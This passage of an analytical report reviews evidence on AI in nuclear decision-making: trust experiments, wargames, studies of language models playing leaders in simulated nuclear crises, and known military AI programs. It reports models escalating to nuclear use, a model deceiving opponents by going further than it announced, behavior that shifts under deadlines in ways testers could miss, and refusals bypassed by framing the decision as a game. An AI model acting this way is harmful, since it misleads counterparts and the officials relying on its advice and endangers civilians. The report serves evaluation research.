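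It is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested system, but in this experiment the system's description had no connection with whether its advice was right. The same could be true of nuclear warning software described as having passed extensive tests on simulated attacks.

### When soldiers trust the machine less

A larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found no over-trust. It used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially when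 many civilians might die. More detailed information closed this gap.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions, because raising trust in AI to the level of trust in people helps only if the AI is trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations encouraged misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

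More senior officers also seem to set conditions on their trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, varying several features of the imagined system at once. Their trust depended on the system's technical performance, how commanders would use it and who would oversee it. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) had found similar concerns among service members asked about fighting alongside AI. Both studies asked respondents what they would trust, which may differ from how they would act on an AI recommendation with only minutes to decide.

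### Wargames with human players

Wargames come closer to a real crisis because players argue among themselves and respond to an opponent. In 2020 the research institute RAND reported on a wargame set in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Players switched their weapons to more autonomous modes to signal resolve, as Schelling's theory would predict, and the weapons' speed led to unintended escalation. No comparison group played the same crisis with slower, human-operated weapons, so the game can't show how much of the escalation was due to AI.

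Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a wargame with comparison groups to study cyberattacks. Their players included military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many who could hack the rival's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The same design could test whether players escalate more when they learn that a rival's warnings come from AI. Max Lamparth and colleagues have run a wargame involving AI-enabled weapons, mainly to compare human experts with language models.

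### From the laboratory to a real crisis

Members of the public are a better stand-in for leaders than they may seem. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments that found political elites generally reacted to experimental changes in the same way as the public. But elites and the public differ considerably in how much they support using nuclear weapons, and an MP answering a survey does not bear a prime minister's responsibility.

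The trust experiments also differ from warning work in how often the machine is wrong. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time, while a warning program might be right every day for years before it made a serious mistake. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. A 12-minute survey can't reproduce years of working with a reliable machine, so it may understate how readily an officer would accept the machine's first bad warning.

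A survey also cannot reproduce the fear and fatigue of a crisis. The cadets could earn bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for completing the study, and no lives depended on whether they identified an aircraft correctly. They worked alone, while a president would hear from several advisers, some of whom might defer to one another.

Participants in these experiments also knew when they were dealing with AI. The Israeli personnel could discount the machine's recommendations because the researchers had labelled the advice as AI-generated. A president might not have such a label, which is why Shanahan wants AI's role disclosed.

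## Experiments on language models in simulated nuclear crises

The harm that misplaced trust in a machine could do depends partly on what the machine recommends. Since 2024, researchers have studied this by having language models play a national leader or a leader's adviser in a simulated crisis. The model reads a description of the crisis and writes a move, usually with its reasons. The share of answers in which models used nuclear weapons has ranged from under 2% to 100%, depending on the experiment. Much of that difference comes from how the experiments were designed, since the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, produced results at both ends of the range.

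### The first tests, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five off-the-shelf models in charge of invented nations and scored how far their actions escalated the conflict. All five escalated in some way, and it was hard to predict when. The models tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They sometimes justified their actions by citing deterrence and the advantages of striking first.

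The wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues, from the same year, simulated a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the human experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both studies, later told Politico it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation".

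### A tournament of 21 crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much more detailed experiment. He had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. The states resembled the Cold War superpowers, one with more nuclear warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

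On every turn, both models went through the same steps without seeing what the other was choosing:

1. They assessed the situation and how far they could believe the opponent.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced what they intended to do, which Payne calls the signal.
4. They chose an action, which did not have to match the signal.

The menu had 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The program told only that model that the change was an accident.

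The table counts each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Crossed the "tactical use" threshold | Threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, out of 658 choices, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had read that the enemy was about to strike first. The two accidental wars show how little room for error a model leaves when it stops just short of all-out war, but how often such accidents happen depends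 on the accident rate that Payne chose.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one, even when threatened. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Models did this 45 times. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models also misled each other. Claude's low-level actions matched what it had announced 84% of the time, but when it chose an action roughly between a nuclear demonstration and a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

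### What "95%" counted

News reports about Payne's study often gave the figure of 95% but differed on what it measured. The paper contains two such figures, each meaning 20 of 21 games. One is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". The other is the share in which at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use.

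King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the first figure in its headline and quoted Payne on the second further down. Tom's Hardware reported the second figure correctly. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) overstated the results by saying that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in only 9 of the 14 simulations it took part in.

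Even the paper's own label, tactical use, is too broad, because Payne applied it to every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that only threaten cities. He reports that three times a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with actual nuclear use may therefore be somewhat lower than 95%, though it was clearly high.

### The effect of a deadline

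GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the tactical-use threshold in 1 of 6 appearances and never beat another model. In games with one, it crossed the threshold in all 8 appearances and won 6 of them. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon because, it wrote, "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

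Payne suggests that OpenAI's safety training made the model less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat outweighed this effect. OpenAI trains its models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters may reward diplomatic language. Payne acknowledges that he can't confirm this from outside the company.

The contrast between 1 in 6 and 8 in 8 is unlikely to be chance, but the deadline may not be the whole cause. The games with deadlines also had different stories, some with much higher stakes, and Payne did not compare otherwise identical games with and without a deadline. In one, the models read that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and in another that defeat would mean the end of the state's independence. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline. This is some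 evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

If it did, testers could easily miss the problem. A model that looked cautious in a slow diplomatic exercise could give very different advice to a president who had ten minutes before missiles landed.

### Answers to 151 scenarios

Whereas Payne ran a few long games, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many short questions. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country faced the decision and how the text described the danger. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

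About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear force. ERNIE, a Chinese model, chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

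The models often changed their answers when Jensen and colleagues repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. DeepSeek did this for 42% of prompts, so two officers who each asked it the same question once might get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear war. Part of this variation comes from a setting that adds randomness to the model's choice of words, and reducing that randomness would probably make the answers more consistent. More consistent answers would not necessarily be safer, though. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models, also chose nuclear use most often.

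The models' answers depended heavily on which state was acting. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of their answers when North Korea faced the decision, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Some of it may also be stereotype, and the benchmark can't separate the two because it has no correct answers. An American planner who used such a model to play North Korea wouldn't know how much of its behavior reflected doctrine and how much reflected stereotype.

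Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was one possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

A model's tendency to escalate was a poor predictor of its answers to other nuclear questions. Gemini was the model most likely to choose no escalation in a crisis, yet it and GLM rejected cooperation on arms control about 70% of the time. Almost all answers on whether states should acquire nuclear weapons advised against it.

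### Reasoning in Japanese

The language a model reasons in can matter even more than the country it advises. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, giving each the last move of a game between two fictional countries. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the opponent, which could not retaliate, and win the game at once. Touchent told the model that its country's leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

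Touchent varied how much the model's side needed the launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to language:

| Position of the model's side | Launches in English | Launches in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing, and could win only by launching | 97% | 90% |
| Level with the opponent | 93% | 17% |
| Already certain to win | 40% | 0% |

Two other Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese in at least some positions. When its side was already winning, Gemini Pro launched 53% of the time in English and 13% in Japanese, but 100% in French and Portuguese. The remaining five models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

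The Japanese prompt might have differed subtly from the English one, or the model might have reasoned differently in Japanese. To separate these explanations, Touchent ran a second test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the position where it was already winning. He combined each prompt language with an instruction to reason only in English or only in Japanese, and ran each combination 30 times.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
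|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

Switching the reasoning from English to Japanese cut the launch rate by 56 percentage points with the English prompt and by 73 with the Japanese one. Changing the prompt language had a smaller effect. Touchent concludes that the result depends on the language of the reasoning, not the prompt. That is slightly too strong, because when the model reasoned in Japanese, switching to the Japanese prompt reduced launches from 11 in 30 runs to 2 in 30, which is unlikely to be chance.

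In the same test, Claude launched in 93% of the English runs in this position when it was told to do all its thinking in English, compared with 40% in the main experiment, without that instruction. The instruction changed nothing about the crisis, and a staff officer could easily write one like it without expecting it to affect the advice.

Touchent found that reasoning written in Japanese often mentioned moral costs or lost lives, though the prompt mentioned neither. In the main experiment's English runs, when Claude's side was already winning, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. But Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, and a model that held back for some other reason might also have used moral language.

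### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results give a rough idea of how much the test itself matters.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options and no winner | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a rival model | Crossed the tactical-use threshold in 17% of appearances |
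| Payne, with deadline | 12 to 20 turns, then the side with more territory won | Crossed it in 100% of appearances |
| Touchent, in English | One last move, an order to win and no possible retaliation | Launched in 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, and their figures differ partly because each game includes many choices. In an average game of Payne's tournament, the two sides made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. Real choices are not independent, since one side's strike makes the other's more likely. Payne counts 28 actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, excluding those on a game's last turn. Even if both sides had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, these actions would make up only about 11% of all choices. A model can therefore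 use nuclear weapons in most games while choosing something else on most turns.

The games also differed in what they rewarded. In Payne's games, escalation won territory, and territory decided the winner. A threat against cities gained more territory once one side had used a nuclear weapon. The instructions included repeated warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or encourage rivals. These rewards and warnings make it less surprising that no model made a concession. In Touchent's game, launching was always the winning move and carried no penalty, so a launch shows that a model will follow such rules even when the result is terrible. It is little evidence of what the model would recommend if the other side could retaliate.

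In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directly tested the role of goals. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed nations with a border dispute and describe their moves freely. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. After League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, so the result is mainly a reason to run a larger experiment.

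Hints of the same effect appear elsewhere. Payne's rules produced a winner in every game, whereas Leo Keay's simulations for RUSI most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study, done before language models were common players, which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

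The options given to the models also affect the results. Two of the five escalation options in Jensen's benchmark were nuclear, so a model that picked at random would have chosen one 40% of the time. When the team repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, the alternatives the models proposed usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Neither the benchmark nor Payne's menu let a model ask for more information, as American officers did when they ended false alarms in 1979 and 1980 by checking the sensor data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how a model would respond to a doubtful warning.

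Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the texts that models learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also have reason to sound more willing in public to use nuclear weapons than they are in private, and a model that learned from published texts would pick up the public stance.

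The choice of model and the choice of test both have large effects on the results. When the two sides in Touchent's game were level, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Both models received the same prompt, so the rules can't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 also launched every time in Touchent's game but almost never in Jensen's benchmark, which its training can't explain. League and Dawson propose measuring these effects by running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, with and without an assigned goal, and with a menu or free choice.

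### Is the model only playing a game?

A model may launch imaginary missiles only because the game calls for it. Touchent provides good evidence for this objection. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. League and Dawson note that wargames also push human players towards action in a way that reality doesn't.

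However, Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton, says in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that major powers already use AI in wargaming, though how far it informs their actual decisions is uncertain. Planners who have a model play the enemy are interested in its moves in the game itself. If it escalates too readily, they may come to expect the same of the real enemy.

Games can also change policy. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled.

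This reply works for wargaming but much less well for other uses. For example, an officer who asks a model to summarise intelligence reports has not told it to win anything. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that studies like Payne's test a role that people will not give to machines. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen's benchmark is better evidence of how models would behave as advisers, because it has them recommend actions without keeping score. Its results are less dramatic than Payne's, as the models very rarely recommended using nuclear weapons and much more often recommended threatening to use them.

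None of the 2026 studies shows that models are more warlike than people, because no human players faced the same tests. Panda and Reddie add that games played only by models provide data about models, not about how human leaders would behave. Running more games doesn't solve this, because a model brings the same biases to each one. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently repeating history instead of responding to those events.

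### Newer models and the people they advise

Developers have since released successors to the leading models in all of these studies, and the new models may behave differently. Payne found some continuity with his earlier work on a previous generation of models, in which OpenAI's were also excessively cooperative and Google's ruthless. That is a reason to repeat the tests on each new model, but a poor basis for assuming that the old percentages still hold.

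Evidence on models from late 2026 is thin. Fitoussi (2026) reports an informal test in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, published on his website. Despite the title, the scenario doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A model leads a country at war and can save 1,000 of that country's civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 21 of 32 when they came from a fictional country, and 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. With the same text, it ordered the strike in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, and never did when the two countries were swapped.

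One scenario on a personal website can't support a general conclusion, but it suggests that the countries involved still affect newer models' answers. Results may also transfer poorly even between models from the same developer and generation, since the pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5.

A larger gap in the research is how people would respond to a model's advice. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice, but they were identifying aircraft, which is very different from deciding whether to threaten nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues say that studies of people working with models are still needed, and the European Leadership Network has argued for experimental wargames on AI decision support. In one possible design, every team would face the same crisis, some with a model's advice and some without, and researchers would compare their decisions.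 Such an experiment should look at nuclear threats as well as strikes, because a team might reject a model's recommendation to launch and still accept its suggestion to put nuclear forces on alert.

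## What nuclear-armed states are known to be doing with AI

Because experiments can't show which AI systems armed forces have bought or how officers use them, the evidence comes from official documents, named officials, press reports based on unnamed sources, and outsiders' inferences, roughly in descending order of reliability. Even officials have reasons to distort the truth. A commander may overstate what AI can do when asking for money, or understate it after promising to keep people in control.

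Governments also differ in how much they publish. Saalman (2026) found in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the United States discloses far more than China about AI in nuclear forces, and that Indian officials are reluctant to discuss it at all. The list of known American projects is therefore long partly because the United States is more open, and a country with few known projects may simply disclose less.

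### American nuclear command

Shanahan divides the work of American nuclear command into five functions. There is some public evidence of AI in most of them, but much of it concerns plans.

| Function | Public evidence of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Force management: upkeep, training, deployment | The Air Force wants an AI agent to handle data on its land-based missiles | Request to industry, 2026 |
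| Planning for nuclear use | No publicly known system | Unknown |
| Situation monitoring, including early warning | Pathfinder merges sensor data for NORAD; Northrop Grumman was developing missile-identification software in 2024 | One tool in use, one in development |
| Decision-making | General Cotton told the Senate that AI would speed up human decisions | Stated plan, 2025 |
| Force direction: sending and carrying out orders | Officials hope AI will help orders travel quickly and securely | Stated hope |

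The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* attributes the hope in the last row to Air Force and Space Force officials. They also said people would always be in the loop, or at least on it. A person in the loop has to approve an action, while a person on the loop only watches and can step in.

Cotton's testimony suggests that the work was at an early stage in March 2025. He said that Strategic Command needed more data scientists and that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML" in nuclear systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision support.

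In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon's priorities for AI were planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear projects continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers. Outside analysts can't see classified programmes, but this judgement fits the public record. It is only partly reassuring, because planning and intelligence also shape a president's view of a crisis.

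Some AI in the nuclear weapons complex has little to do with launch decisions. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, published a strategy for using AI to design, manufacture and inspect them. An AI mistake in this work might make a warhead unreliable, but it would not cause a false warning of attack.

Fear of AI can also influence plans for new weapons. Saalman cites a 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that suggested the United States explore road-mobile missiles, partly because AI and better sensors might expose its submarines. Sanchez and Stefanick consider that threat remote. The report was only a proposal, but it shows how people can use a predicted breakthrough to argue for more weapons before anyone has achieved it.

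### Requests, contracts, trials and working systems

In July 2026 the US Air Force published a request for information about an AI agent to help maintain its 400 Minuteman III missiles. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026), data about the missiles are spread across about 60 unconnected systems, including local hard drives, and staff spend many hours compiling them to judge, for example, when parts need replacing. Earlier attempts to combine the data failed. The notice describes no role for AI in launching the missiles, and a request for information doesn't commit the Air Force to buying anything.

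A contract is stronger evidence because it commits money, but it doesn't show that the product works. Air, formerly Govini, won $31 million to look for weak points in the missile fleet's supply chain. Trials provide some evidence that a product works, under conditions the testers choose. In August 2026 the Air Force announced that an AI agent had used live infrared data to steer a modified F-16 towards an airborne target. Saalman's survey includes this aircraft because such systems could one day support nuclear forces, but the connection is loose.

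A system counts as fielded once ordinary units rely on it for real work. The best-documented American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran.

### AI in the war on Iran

Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on a single map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. Other software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike each one, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Since then, analysts have become able to use language models to query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

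The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had probably chosen many of those targets in advance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

There is good evidence that AI played a part in this, but the evidence on how it was used is weaker. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said people would always make the final decision to fire. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* points out that he did not name any of the tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was more specific about how Maven identifies targets and generates courses of action, though he was speaking at a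 conference held by the company that makes it.

The evidence that the US military used Anthropic's Claude comes mainly from press reports. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. However, a Reuters report cited in The Statesman's *War by algorithm* said it was unclear how the military had used Anthropic's tools. The Soufan Center (2026) called it "highly likely" that analysts had used Claude to find patterns and guide operations, but it inferred this from Palantir's contracts and the software's design.

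The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Any tests the military ran on Claude may therefore be little help in predicting how its replacement will fail.

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps didn't show that it had become a school. Klare considers AI's role unclear. He writes that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also cites officials who thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Even software that worked perfectly could have passed on the outdated record, and a faster process leaves reviewers less time to notice such errors.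 In a war with China, records with a similar gap might not show that a radar or command post served nuclear forces.

The campaign also provides some evidence about counterforce, since American forces were attacking Iran's missile sites. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% by the second week. The United States may have found fewer than 90% of the launchers, since Iran may have been saving missiles or its commanders may have lost touch with their units. If the missiles had been nuclear, the remaining 10% of attacks would still have been far too many.

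### Russia's Perimeter and Poseidon

Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", is the best-known example of automation in nuclear command. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, and from the American writers David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson. As they describe it, the system works in five steps:

1. Senior leaders switch it on when they fear a nuclear attack.
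2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. If there are such signs, the system checks whether it can still reach the military leadership.
4. If it can't, the authority to launch passes to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers fire command rockets, which transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they fly.

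In this version, officers in a bunker make the final decision and could refuse to launch if they suspected that the sensors were wrong. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time orders from national leaders, and treats a false signal from it as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war. The two descriptions could both be true if the officers act without orders from national leaders. If there are no officers, a false signal could lead directly to a launch.

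The system's current condition is uncertain. An older report, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, described it as still in place but on lower alert. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had left his post as chief of staff of the rocket forces in 1996, said that it was working and had been improved. Warrior Maven notes that it isn't clear what he meant by either claim. According to Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a translation of a Russian news report, he was also warning the United States against putting missiles in Europe, so he had a motive to make Russian retaliation sound certain.

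Nothing public shows that Perimeter uses machine learning, and fixed rules would be enough for the steps above. The Moscow Times (2020) reports that President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems however modern they already were, but it does not identify the technology involved. Russia has good reason to want better warning because its early-warning satellites and radars decayed after the Soviet collapse, before the government began to modernise them, according to the Nautilus Institute. Outsiders now find it harder to follow the modernisation because Russia cut off access to several useful websites after invading Ukraine (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024).

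Less is known about the software in Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the drone would have to navigate by itself for most of a voyage. It could do this with motion sensors and stored maps of the seabed, which don't require modern AI. Whether it can also choose a target or evade pursuers without instructions is not publicly known. Poseidon would leave leaders more time than a missile does, because even at 100 kilometres an hour, a journey of 7,000 kilometres would take almost three days. But if the two sides agreed to a ceasefire before it arrived, Russia would need a way to stop it.

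### China

Official Chinese documents describe China's aims more than specific systems. A white paper from November 2025 lists strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China is developing for its nuclear forces. The white paper does not describe an AI system for nuclear command, though Saalman expects AI to help handle the large amounts of data these capabilities involve.

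Procurement records and technical reports describe some of China's military work on AI. In 2020 a Chinese military unit reportedly bought an AI platform that detects cyber threats. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which are hard to track because they manoeuvre in flight. Saalman also lists weapons that AI could improve, such as the DF-26 missile and the H-20 bomber, but this does not show that they use AI.

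A report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute describes how China's nuclear command may work. Launch orders would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the missile units. Warning data would pass through regional command posts that also run conventional operations. If so, software that China buys for conventional war could affect its nuclear warnings even if only humans handle launch orders.

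Chinese scholars write openly about the strategic risks. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University warned that AI could weaken but not destroy nuclear deterrence by making mobile launchers easier to find. The report suggested protecting them by deceiving the other side's software or attacking its sensors. It also said that better reconnaissance could help by giving distrustful leaders more reliable information.

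This is good evidence that Chinese experts worry about the same escalation paths as American ones, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government plans. Saalman notes that Chinese analyses draw heavily on Western writing, so an American who reads them for signs of Chinese intentions may partly be reading ideas that came from American writing.

### The other six nuclear-armed states

Indian officials have linked AI to building nuclear-capable missiles, but not to commanding them. In February 2025 the head of a defence laboratory said the lab was using AI to streamline production of several missile types, including the Agni, which can carry a nuclear warhead. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman suggests that India's Mirage 2000 jets may include AI, but this is a guess based on France's upgrades to its own.

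The United Kingdom plans to link sensors and weapons through a "digital targeting web" by 2027, and France set up a defence AI agency in 2024. Both serve the armed forces in general, and little is public about AI in either country's nuclear command. Pakistan's air force has had an AI centre since 2020, but nothing reliable is known about AI in the country's nuclear forces.

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it publishes nothing about how it would command them. Its army has acknowledged using software to help select targets in Gaza.

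North Korean state media reported in 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system. This may refer to standing orders for officers rather than an automated launch system, but an enemy planning to attack the leadership would have no safe way to find out.

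### Ukrainian strikes on Russian nuclear forces

CNN reported that a false AI finding about a Chinese ship led US forces to prepare an interception. This is the most direct known case of an AI error affecting a confrontation between nuclear-armed states. AI played a smaller or less certain part in two larger conflicts.

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea, and days later Ukraine attacked another near Orsk. These radars detect ballistic missiles and can't track low-flying drones, so the military benefit to Ukraine is unclear. No public evidence shows that AI guided the attacks.

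Russia revised its nuclear doctrine that November, and the new text lists a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. AI is very unlikely to be the reason for the change. Putin had announced it in September, during a dispute over whether Ukraine could fire Western missiles deep into Russia, and much of the text was a warning to Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters.

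On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks hidden near Russian air bases. Ukraine's security service said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. The attack is an example of entanglement, because the bombers it targeted could carry nuclear weapons but Russia was using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

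According to the security service, people piloted the drones over mobile networks, and AI flew a drone along a planned route if it lost its signal. The AI may have saved some of the drones, but smuggling them to the bases mattered much more.

Russia responded with heavy conventional attacks and did not use nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that a nuclear-armed state can lose part of its nuclear force without responding with nuclear weapons. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

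### Fabricated media in the India–Pakistan fighting

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, attacking each other's air bases with missiles and drones. A manipulated video on social media showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Social media users also shared an AI-made image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi. Much of the false material was made without AI: people passed off video-game scenes and old footage from other wars as footage of the fighting. Some Indian television channels also falsely reported attacks on Pakistani cities.

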